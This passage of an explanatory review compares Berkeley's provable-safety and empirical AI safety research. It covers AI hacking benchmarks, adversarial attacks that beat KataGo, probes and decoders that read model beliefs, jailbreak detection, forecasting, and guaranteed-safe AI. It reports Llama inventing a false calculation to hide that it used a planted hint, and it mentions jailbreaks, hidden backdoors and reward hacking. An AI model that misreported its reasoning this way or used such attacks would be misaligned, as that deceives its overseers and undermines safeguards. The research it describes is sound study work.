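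Claude Sonnet 4 had the best result on the full main task, 17.9 per cent. On a random subset of 300 tasks, GPT-5 reached 22.0 per cent with extended reasoning and 7.7 per cent without it. Scores then rose quickly. Anthropic's Mythos reached 83.1 per cent in April 2026, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst. In August, TrendAI (2026), a unit of the security company Trend Micro, announced 97 per cent for a system that uses seven models from four providers, compared with 93.2 per cent for the previous leader. Developers generally report the figures for closed models themselves, as *Feyospace-v1* (2026) notes, and they may not give their agents the same tools or time.

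Some of the rise could come from memorization, because many tests of this kind use bugs already described in public, as Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) points out. Wang, Shi and colleagues tested for this by comparing results on flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended. They found no significant difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, solved 11.9 per cent of the earlier flaws and 12.5 per cent of the later ones. But the newest flaw in CyberGym dates from April 2025, so the developers of later models could have trained on all of its flaws.

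depthfirst argues that the main task is now saturated. Some of the remaining failures come from mismatches between the description, the fix and the recorded crash, so the difference between 90 and 95 per cent may have little to do with skill. Song's group has since released *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), which also tests whether agents can find flaws without a description and repair them. It has 920 tasks. Another benchmark that Berkeley directed tests whether agents can develop working exploits, as Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) describes.

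The stronger evidence of real ability in the original paper comes from flaws that nobody had reported, which no model could have memorised. The team ran agents on current versions of 431 projects without any hints. GPT-5 found 22 new vulnerabilities and GPT-4.1 found seven, four of which GPT-5 also found. The agents had incidentally found nine others during the main test, which makes 34 in total.

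A higher score on CyberGym doesn't mean anything has become safer. Defenders can use the same skill to find flaws first, but whether they benefit more than attackers depends partly on how well agents repair code. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which Song co-authored, measured how well agents exploit flaws and how well they patch them. OpenAI's Codex CLI patched 90 per cent of the flaws it was given and exploited 32.5 per cent, while Anthropic's Claude Code patched 87.5 per cent and exploited 57.5 per cent. The other agents tested were about as good at attack as at defence, so the advantage to defenders is far from general.

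### Beating a superhuman Go program

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), by Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues including Russell, describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo searches through possible continuations before each move. The team expected it to be unusually hard to exploit because it plays far better than people do and had already trained against an opponent by playing itself.

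Their adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. In training it played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The team could query that network on any position but could not see its weights. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

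The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The team then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

They trained a second adversary against the protected program. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo didn't search, and 95.7 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players. With ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour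 on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo.

The adversary loses to human amateurs, but its method is simple enough for people to copy. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time without a computer's help. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other players have used the method against several other leading programs.

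KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a later version that searched only lightly. After more training, the adversary used a slightly different ring and won 47 per cent of games against that version searching 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first continued KataGo's own approach, the second ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve, and the third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer. The table gives the results of ring attacks trained against each defence.

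| Defence | Positions KataGo or its replacement examined per move | Games the attack won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
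| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence failed against at least one new attack. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the attackers had different amounts of training and the defenders different amounts of search, but the 4 per cent shows that the nine rounds made attacks harder for a new attacker. Tseng and colleagues also found a new weakness in the December 2023 version, which another adversary could induce to give away two stones for no reason. That attack won 91 per cent of games when KataGo used little search.

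### Rebuild the system or reduce the failure rate

CHAI treats the Go result as evidence for building a different kind of system. Russell (2023), in *CHAI Progress Report May 2022*, uses it to illustrate the "severe vulnerabilities and unpredictable failure modes" of deep learning, and calls for systems built on well-founded principles that people can prove will work. The Go experiments support this conclusion only if the weakness comes from deep learning itself, other deep learning systems share it, and a better-founded system would avoid it without losing most of its ability.

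The evidence on the source of the weakness is suggestive. Several programs have it, and it persisted both after extra training and in a new type of network. But these programs all learned in much the same way, by playing copies of themselves, and a copy rarely sets a trap that the original would fall into. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. They suggest methods that train a program against a varied population of opponents, but they did not try them. If one of those methods worked, it would implicate self-play rather than deep learning in general.

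The argument that other systems have comparable weaknesses is stronger. Go should be easy to defend because the program is superhuman and the attacker has few options, so failure there is a bad sign for messier tasks. Researchers have also found attacks that defeat image classifiers and the safeguards of language models. Even so, Wang, Gleave and colleagues acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable.

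The experiments provide the least evidence on whether a better-founded system would do better, because none was tested. No one could prove that a practical Go program never loses a game it could have won. Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible states, so perfect play is out of reach and every real program has weak spots. A proof would have to cover something narrower, such as when a pass can matter. The rule about passing rests on an exact argument of this kind, so KataGo can no longer lose by passing too early, however the adversary plays. The next adversary attacked a part of the game that the rule didn't cover.

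CHAI's central idea, that a system should be uncertain about what people want, would not have saved KataGo's ring of stones either, because KataGo already had the right objective, which was to win under the rules it was playing by. Less confidence in its evaluation of the position might have helped. The result therefore fits Russell's founding argument for the centre less well than it fits Steinhardt's view that errors in P deserve as much attention as errors in U.

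The empirical groups measure failure and try to reduce it. This works if the failures measured today predict the failures that matter later, and the Go results also suggest that they may not. A developer who saw the original adversary win none of 50 games might have declared the problem solved, but further training made the attack work again. *The Many Faces of Robustness* found something similar for accidental failures, where remedies that worked on one distribution shift did not help with another.

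The computing power an attacker needs to find a new attack is a more useful measure. By that measure the defences had some effect. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found that each gain in win rate took more computing power against the retrained KataGo, and thought that much more training of this kind might make the computing power needed for attacks prohibitive. Attackers were still well ahead in 2024. The separately trained attacker in the table needed less than 5 per cent of the computing power that had gone into the program it beat, and in the nine-round defence, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

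The original Go paper, which Russell co-authored, ended by recommending more work on robust training and defences, which is much closer to the empirical groups' position than to CHAI's report. Tseng and colleagues went further and thought that a robust Go program would probably need "significant design changes". Most of their proposals would keep deep learning: more efficient ways of generating attacks to train on, different opponents, and defences that update while an attacker is still probing. Neither paper includes a direct test of CHAI's inference, which would pair KataGo's network with an exact procedure for deciding which groups of stones are safe, then train a new adversary against the combination.

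## Interpretability and forecasting: studying the systems that exist and predicting the next ones

The definition of an assistance game doesn't specify how to build the machine. A theorem about the best policy therefore applies equally to hand-written code and to a trained neural network, whether engineers build the machine in five years or fifty. The theory gives CHAI's researchers little reason to look inside today's networks or to predict when more capable ones will arrive.

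Steinhardt treats both interpretability and forecasting as central. In *Aligning Massive Models*, a talk to AI researchers, Steinhardt (2023) compared trained networks to biological systems, because developers don't engineer their behaviour as they would an aircraft's and because new behaviours can appear as networks grow. On that view, anyone responsible for a system's safety has to find out what it computes after training and needs some warning of what the next system will do. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that made him a fellow in 2023, describes his project as building AI systems that explain other AI systems, along with ways to check those explanations without trusting the systems that wrote them.

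### Looking for what a model knows

A language model that imitates people will repeat their mistakes, and one trained on ratings may learn to make errors that raters can't detect. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues, including Steinhardt, tried to avoid these problems by reading a model's activations (the numbers its layers compute as it processes text) instead of its answers. The models they used are long out of date, but the idea and its main weakness still matter for reading a model's beliefs from its activations.

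Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), starts from yes–no questions and turns each into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes both texts, x⁺ and x⁻, and the researchers record its activations, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻). One obvious difference between the two is that they end in different words. To remove it, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. A probe, which is a small classifier, then turns what is left, φ̃(x), into a probability that the text is true:

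p(x) = σ(w · φ̃(x) + b)

The probe learns w and b, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Nobody tells the probe the right answers. It learns by minimising the sum of two terms, averaged over all the questions:

consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency term is small when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. A probe could satisfy that by giving every statement a probability of 0.5, and the confidence term penalises this. The table shows the calculation for some possible answers to the question about cats.

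| p("Yes" is true) | p("No" is true) | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) to get a final answer, which gives 0.85 for "Yes" in the first row. The last row has the same total as the first, even though its answer is that cats are not mammals. So at best, the two terms sort statements into two groups without showing which group is true. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling was more accurate on the test set, though they also describe a way to choose the labelling without knowing the answers.

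Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted to split evenly between the two options, were right 67.2 per cent of the time. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7 per cent, so the activations held much information that CCS missed. Another test put a series of wrongly answered questions in front of the real one. Most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent. CCS's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent, which suggests that the activations still carried the right answers when the model's output was wrong.

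Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the probe may be finding something other than the model's knowledge. They worked at Google DeepMind, and one of them was Rohin Shah, who had studied how to learn people's biases while at Berkeley. Their proof applies to any yes–no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z. If a probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 whenever the letter is there, and the reverse when it isn't, both terms of its loss are zero. The probe is then perfectly consistent and confident, even though its output doesn't depend on which answer is true.

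The proof doesn't show that training would ever produce such a probe, so they ran experiments. In one, they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts containing film reviews. Accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes sorted the texts perfectly by the added word. In a more realistic version, the text included the opinion of Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and the probes learned her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. With a model trained to follow instructions, this happened only when the text repeated her view several times. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) argues that the probes fail because subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, but the next most prominent one needn't be knowledge.

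CHAI's researchers had met this problem before, in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone doesn't determine a reward function. The ambiguity remains when researchers study a network's activations instead of a person's behaviour, because many properties still fit the data and they need an extra assumption to choose one. But they have an advantage with networks because they can change an activation and see what the network does differently, which nobody can do with a person's preferences.

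### Training one model to describe another

CCS answers one kind of question. Transluce, Steinhardt's nonprofit lab, has since trained models to answer open questions about another model's activations in plain English. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, applied this to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Steinhardt is again a co-author. Their system has two parts:

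- The encoder reads the activations at one of Llama's middle layers. It has a dictionary of 32,768 directions, or "concepts", and for each token (a word or part of one) it keeps only the 16 that are most active.
- The decoder is a copy of Llama with a small set of extra trainable weights. It receives the surviving concepts and a question, and writes an answer.

The encoder never receives the question, so it has to pass on concepts that are useful for many questions. The decoder receives these concepts but not the original activations, so a person can trace any answer back to a short list of concepts. A separate program has already described each concept based on the texts that activate it most.

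Most of the training needs no labels. Huang and colleagues cut passages of web text into three pieces of 16 tokens each. Llama processes the first two, the encoder compresses the activations from the second, and the decoder is trained to predict the third. They then freeze the encoder and train the decoder on questions about Llama's assumptions about a user, such as marital status. In an early run, nearly a third of the concepts became inactive, so they added a training term that moves inactive concepts towards the current activations, which kept more than 90 per cent of all concepts active.

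In one test, researchers asked Llama for the 9,950th to the 9,999th prime numbers, which it hadn't memorised, and put the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to invent a clever calculation. Decoders that read its activations revealed the hint far more often. Another test used jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous instructions. The decoder read activations from the prompt alone, before Llama replied. When the prompt disguised the request as a dream, the decoder named the harmful action 50 per cent of the time. Every other method, including asking Llama about the conversation afterwards, stayed below 30 per cent.

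The limit of 16 concepts makes the answers traceable but discards information. A version without the limit got the best results on the prime numbers, and removing the limit more than tripled the success rate on one of the other jailbreaks. More training data narrowed the gap between the two versions in several tests, although the quality of the concepts began to level off at around 100 million tokens.

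Another example shows how hard it is to check an explanation. Llama usually justifies refusing a harmful request by citing the user's safety. Huang and colleagues asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, and about half the time the decoder mentioned legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description mentioning legal contexts. This is weak evidence that Llama refuses out of concern about liability, because the question invites an answer about self-interest. The concept's description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active on plenty of harmless prompts.

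The other example is much better supported. Llama often gives 9.11 as larger than 9.9. The decoder's output mentioned times and dates in about 30 per cent of such cases, and date concepts were among the most active in over 90 per cent. Earlier researchers had suppressed date-related neurons in Llama and found that this corrected the errors. No one has tested the liability explanation by changing the suspected cause in this way.

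### Look-ahead in a chess network

CHAI's nearest counterpart relies on this kind of intervention. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) examines whether a network that plays chess well has learned to consider future moves or only recognises good-looking positions. The researchers studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The full engine searches through continuations, but they switched that search off, so any look-ahead had to happen inside the network. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes it unusually easy to study.

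The researchers chose 22,500 chess puzzles that Leela solves but a weaker version of it doesn't. In each, the player makes the first move, the opponent replies, and the player makes the third. If Leela looks ahead, the third move should affect its choice of the first.

To test this, they altered each puzzle slightly, for example by removing a piece, in a way that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then used a technique called activation patching, running Leela on the original puzzle while copying in the activations of a single square, at a single layer, from the altered version. If the copied activations spoil Leela's answer, the answer depended on information held at that square. Copying the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower its probability from 50 to 13 per cent.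 Excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, the most influential of the other 61 squares reduced the log odds by an average of 0.55.

They also found a component that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe could read the third move from the activations with 92 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 15 per cent accurate on an untrained copy of the network, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself.

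Patching, the carrying component and the probe all support the same conclusion, which makes this evidence stronger than the evidence for CCS. The researchers also knew the best moves in advance and what look-ahead would involve, whereas nobody can write down the correct contents of a language model's beliefs. Their conclusion covers hard puzzles that Leela gets right, many of them involving sacrifices, and they don't claim to know the algorithm. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that Leela looks up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, but both varied a great deal with the position. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), tests on puzzles where Leela "forgets" the solution indicate that preferences learned in training can override look-ahead, so finding a mechanism in a network doesn't establish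 that it determines what the network does.

### Predicting the next systems

In August 2021, Steinhardt's group paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. The table gives the first year's forecasts and results.

| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
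| MATH | Mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Exam questions from high school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Classifying pictures that an attacker has altered | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90 per cent ranges. The best MATH score when they made their predictions was 6.9 per cent, and they expected it to pass 50 per cent only in 2025, which Steinhardt had thought surprisingly fast. It reached 50.3 per cent in less than a year. The timing made the result look slightly more impressive, because the record score came out on the day the forecasts fell due. The prizes were also small, at about $20 per person for each question. But Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record,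 and 50.3 per cent was around the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

Steinhardt thought most machine learning researchers would have done worse. His 2023 follow-up, *AI forecasting two years in*, records that he registered his own predictions for MATH and MMLU from then on. Forecasters have since come closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts with the 2025 results. The median respondent expected a top score of 40 per cent on FrontierMath's very hard problems, and the actual top score was 40.7, though on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the median forecast was 20 points too low.

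These numbers matter to the disagreement at Berkeley because rebuilding AI on new foundations takes time. In 2022, the year MATH scores ran three years ahead of the forecast, Russell described the assistance-game framework as being in its first phase. If capable systems arrive early, developers will probably build them by present methods, and tools for examining such systems become more urgent. The contest also gave Steinhardt some concern about safety, because progress fell short only on the robustness benchmark, though that was one test in one year. Even an accurate benchmark forecast leaves out what people most want to know in advance, such as whether a system will hide its mistakes.

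### Language models as forecasters

Hendrycks and colleagues had proposed using machine learning to give decision-makers better forecasts. In another paper from Steinhardt's group, *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested language models on 914 yes–no questions from forecasting sites. They scored each forecast with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

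The best language model without outside information scored 0.208, where lower is better, and the combined forecast of the sites' human users scored 0.149. Halawi and colleagues then built a system that searches for news published before the date of the forecast, discards irrelevant articles, summarises the rest and reasons about the question several times before averaging the answers. They also trained one of its models on reasoning that had beaten the crowd on older questions. The system scored 0.179, and averaging its forecast with the crowd's gave 0.146, slightly better than the crowd alone. On its own, the system scored 0.240 to the crowd's 0.247 on a selected 22 per cent of forecasts, which were made early, with at least five relevant articles and while the crowd's forecast was between 30 and 70 per cent. That lead is barely larger than the standard errors, which the researchers say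 are probably too small.

The gap has since almost closed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI models with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the models weren't compared with current human forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair. It doesn't apply to live contests such as the seasonal Metaculus Cup. An AI won the cup for the first time in September, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

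In the newest result, also from live forecasting, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots lost by 12.08 points, so the claim of near-equality applies only to the best bots.

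Governments would get the most use from conditional forecasts, such as how a new rule would change the number of accidents. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts expected gradual improvement but still rated the systems below the best human forecasters.

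### Checking that a machine is uncertain

A machine in an assistance game also makes a kind of forecast about what a person wants. A neural network trained to play such games might score well without making such forecasts, by learning behaviors that work in training.

Suppose two assistants both stop in training whenever the user reaches for the off switch. One keeps a probability for each thing the user might want and treats the gesture as evidence of what that is. The other has learned to stop when a hand moves towards a red button. If the user later objects by email, only the first has a reason to stop. More tests would catch some habits like the second assistant's, but only in situations that somebody thought to test. Distinguishing the two in general requires examining their internals, so CHAI's design then depends on tools from the empirical groups' side of the field. Jenner and colleagues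 raise the related worry that networks which learn to optimise internally could pose new risks, and they suggest Leela as a place to study them.

CHAI's researchers could reply that a designer can build uncertainty into an assistant in a form people can inspect. Laidlaw and colleagues' AssistanceZero already does this to some extent, since its network outputs a probability for every type of block in every cell of the house. In simulation, the researchers know the plan for the house, so they could score those probabilities as Halawi and colleagues scored forecasts. About 70 per cent of the cells given a 70 per cent chance of being stone should turn out to be stone. But the assistant could work without the tree search that uses these probabilities to choose actions, so the probabilities people can read may not determine its actions. Researchers could test this with patching, by altering the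 network's internal estimate of the goal and checking whether the assistant then builds something else.

CCS would be a poor tool for this, because its confidence term penalises a probability of 50% even when that is correct. A better probe would learn from simulated games in which Bayes' rule gives the correct probabilities. That works for Minecraft houses, but nobody knows real users' true preferences, so there is nothing to train the probe on and no outcome to score it against.

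Interpretability might therefore show that a network represents several possible preferences and acts on them, but not whether the real preferences are among them. Carey's robot with the wrong sign in its reward function would pass a check for uncertainty, because it is uncertain about θ.

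## Proof, experiment and thought experiment as evidence of safety

CHAI and the empirical groups also differ over what would justify relying on an AI system. In CHAI's 2023 report, Russell wrote that a system's designers must be able to prove that it will work in a wide range of situations, including unexpected ones, and that it is not enough for it to seem to work. He thought this mattered even more for large language models, because nobody designs them in the traditional sense or knows the principles by which they do their tasks. Steinhardt puts more trust in well-chosen experiments, and uses thought experiments to work out what to look for in them.

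### What a proof of safety contains

In October 2022, CHAI brought 51 people to Berkeley to plan research on provably safe AI, including specialists in programming languages, control theory, safety engineering, philosophy and law. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for the meeting and, according to CHAI's *NSF Convergence Accelerator Workshop*, would use the final report to decide whether to fund a grant programme of up to $40 million. The Berkeley computer scientist Sanjit Seshia spoke about what researchers can state and prove about software and physical agents. Participants also discussed whether transparent components with well-defined meanings could be combined into general AI, and how to secure the world's computers so that unsafe AI could not run on them. The plans went well beyond checking software, as NSF's suggested topics included human–robot interaction and fair access.

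Russell and Seshia later joined 15 others, including Joseph Halpern from CHAI's founding team, in describing what a proof would need. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
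- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model, or a limit on the probability that it does not.

For example, a neural network might steer a hospital delivery robot at up to 2 metres per second. The specification could be that the robot must never be moving when it touches a person. The world model might assume that nobody walks faster than 1.5 metres per second, that the sensors detect everyone nearby, and that the brakes take 0.2 seconds to engage and then stop the robot within another second. The robot travels at most 1.4 metres before it stops, and a person can walk 1.8 metres in that time. A simple program that brakes whenever anyone comes within 3.2 metres therefore meets the specification, whatever route the network chooses.

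This proof covers every path a person might take at walking speed, so no one has to predict which one she will take. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people this way because they doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable. The proof also requires no understanding of the network. But the robot could still hit someone even if the proof contains no mistake. A child running at 3 metres per second covers 3.6 metres before the robot stops, and a nurse might step out of a doorway one metre ahead.

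Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives some of the levels.

| Component | Lower levels | Higher levels |
|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited |
| Safety specification (0–7) | 1: the intuitions of human judges | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
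| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests; 4: an automated search for inputs that cause failures | 9: a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure |

Most of the empirical groups' tests and attacks would fall in the lower half of the verifier scale. Dalrymple and colleagues think a strong guarantee needs at least level 8, where a search can stop at any point and report how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not covered.

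CHAI's assistance game is one possible source of a specification. A verifier might check that an assistant is provably beneficial to the human in the game, much as the off-switch theorem proves an ideal robot will defer to a rational person. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that this may require assumptions about how people's behaviour reflects their preferences, and that it shares many of the difficulties of learning rewards.

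### If the world model is wrong

The world may be too complicated for anyone to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that designers can include the model's uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an ε of one in 1,000, the guarantee falls from 90 per cent over 100 steps to 37 per cent over 1,000. A 99 per cent guarantee over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about one in 100,000.

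Someone still has to find out what ε is, usually by comparing the model with the world. If a model makes no errors in N independent trials, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that its error rate is below about 3/N. Establishing a rate below one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials without an error, in conditions like those of actual use. The guarantee then depends on an experiment and has the weaknesses of one.

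Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system reliably carrying out complicated plans, which it could do only in a world predictable enough to model. This argument is less convincing, because a dangerous system needs to find only one plan that works, whereas the world model has to cover every relevant way of causing harm. The system's predictions might also come from a network that nobody can interpret, so people would still have no model they could audit.

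The best reply from Dalrymple and colleagues is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. A company that tests a car for a year assumes that next year's traffic will be similar, but it may never say so. Regulators can challenge an assumption more easily if it is written down. Dalrymple and colleagues also want the system to monitor itself for signs that the model is wrong and to hand over to a trusted backup if it finds any. A self-driving car on a motorway, for example, could not safely just switch off.

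### If the network is too large to verify

Even fairly simple properties of ordinary software take specialists a lot of work to prove, and a large neural network is much harder to analyse. Dalrymple and colleagues propose several ways round this:

- The verifier can check each output and leave the network alone.
- Engineers can specify safety for the whole system. It is difficult to define what counts as correctly recognising a pedestrian, but much easier to define a collision.
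- AI can do most of the work of finding proofs. Checking a finished proof takes only a few hundred lines of code, so people would not need to trust the AI that found it.

Checking outputs works well for outputs like computer programs but badly for a chatbot's advice, because whether advice is harmful depends on who receives it and what they do next. A designer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but verifying this would take a reliable way to read a network's beliefs, and the problems with Contrast-Consistent Search show how hard that is. Substituting something easier to measure encourages reward hacking. Better theorem provers would not remove these problems, because the difficulty is in deciding what to prove.

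AI systems have become much better at mathematics since the Berkeley workshop, which supports the expectation that finding proofs will become easier. It is weaker evidence about the world model and the specification. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) came out of an NSF workshop at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025, whose participants included Claire Tomlin from Berkeley and Andrea Bajcsy, a CHAI graduate. That workshop shows continued interest in the wider subject, but it does not establish that anyone can verify a frontier model.

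### What testing can establish

Dalrymple and colleagues support their case against relying on tests with examples. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone could also give a model a backdoor that testers would find extremely hard to detect without knowing its trigger. The paper also cites the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but engineers later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade as their theoretical understanding improved. This is a good argument for theory, though bridge engineers also test their materials.

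Dalrymple and colleagues do accept that tests can support a numerical claim. They conclude that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is slightly generous, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would have a 37 per cent chance of the same clean record. Reaching 95 per cent confidence would take about three million miles without an intervention. They also point out that the estimate might stop holding if other drivers became more aggressive around self-driving cars.

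Dalrymple and colleagues still support testing. They recommend a portfolio that includes evaluations that need few resources as well as ambitious proofs, because nobody knows when AI will reach each level of danger. They also think narrow guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, would be useful even if the larger programme failed. This position is more flexible than the one in CHAI's 2023 report, although Russell put his name to both.

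### Steinhardt's case for experiments and thought experiments

In his 2019 overview, Steinhardt doubted that anyone could get alignment right through abstract arguments without a lot of practical experience of which methods work. Experiments can show that a supposed solution fails, or expose a problem nobody had considered. A concrete failure can also persuade people who would ignore an argument. But he thought machine learning researchers undervalued abstract reasoning, such as asking what would happen if a system optimised its reward as far as possible.

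Steinhardt developed these views in early 2022 in "More Is Different for AI", a series of essays that contrasts two approaches to future risks. Researchers who take the Engineering approach start with problems in existing systems and consider which will get worse. Those who take the Philosophy approach reason about very advanced systems, even in scenarios that would be impossible today. For example, an engineer might study why self-driving cars fail in unfamiliar conditions, while a philosopher might expect more data to solve that problem and worry about tasks for which people cannot provide the right answers even in principle. Steinhardt started out mostly on the Engineering side but came to believe that most machine learning researchers greatly underrate Philosophy. The labels fit the Berkeley programmes only loosely, since CHAI's researchers also train agents and attack Go programs.

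Steinhardt changed his mind because trends in AI can break. His series takes its title from a 1972 essay in which the physicist Philip Anderson argued that a large enough change in quantity can produce a change in kind. Steinhardt (2022), in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, expects the same of machine learning, because scaling up a system can give it abilities that nobody designed. In one of his examples, researchers trained networks on artificial mathematics and logic problems. After 1,000 training steps, the networks got every training example right and almost every new example wrong. Their accuracy on new examples rose suddenly after about 100,000 steps and was nearly perfect by a million. Anyone who stopped training at 50,000 steps would have concluded that the networks could only memorise.

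Steinhardt says that predicting AI by extrapolating trends is self-defeating, because one of the trends is towards more frequent surprises. He cites four shifts, which he dates to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and admits that his choice of examples is probably biased. The sudden failures he found with Pan and Bhatia, such as the car that parks on the slip road, are more direct evidence that a system can get worse without warning as it grows.

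Current systems are an imperfect guide to future ones, so Steinhardt adds other reference points, which he calls anchors. Humans are one, because future systems may acquire abilities that people have and present machines lack, but researchers who use this anchor risk assuming that machines resemble people in other ways too. Another anchor is the thought experiment, in which researchers treat a future system as an ideal optimiser and consider what it would do.

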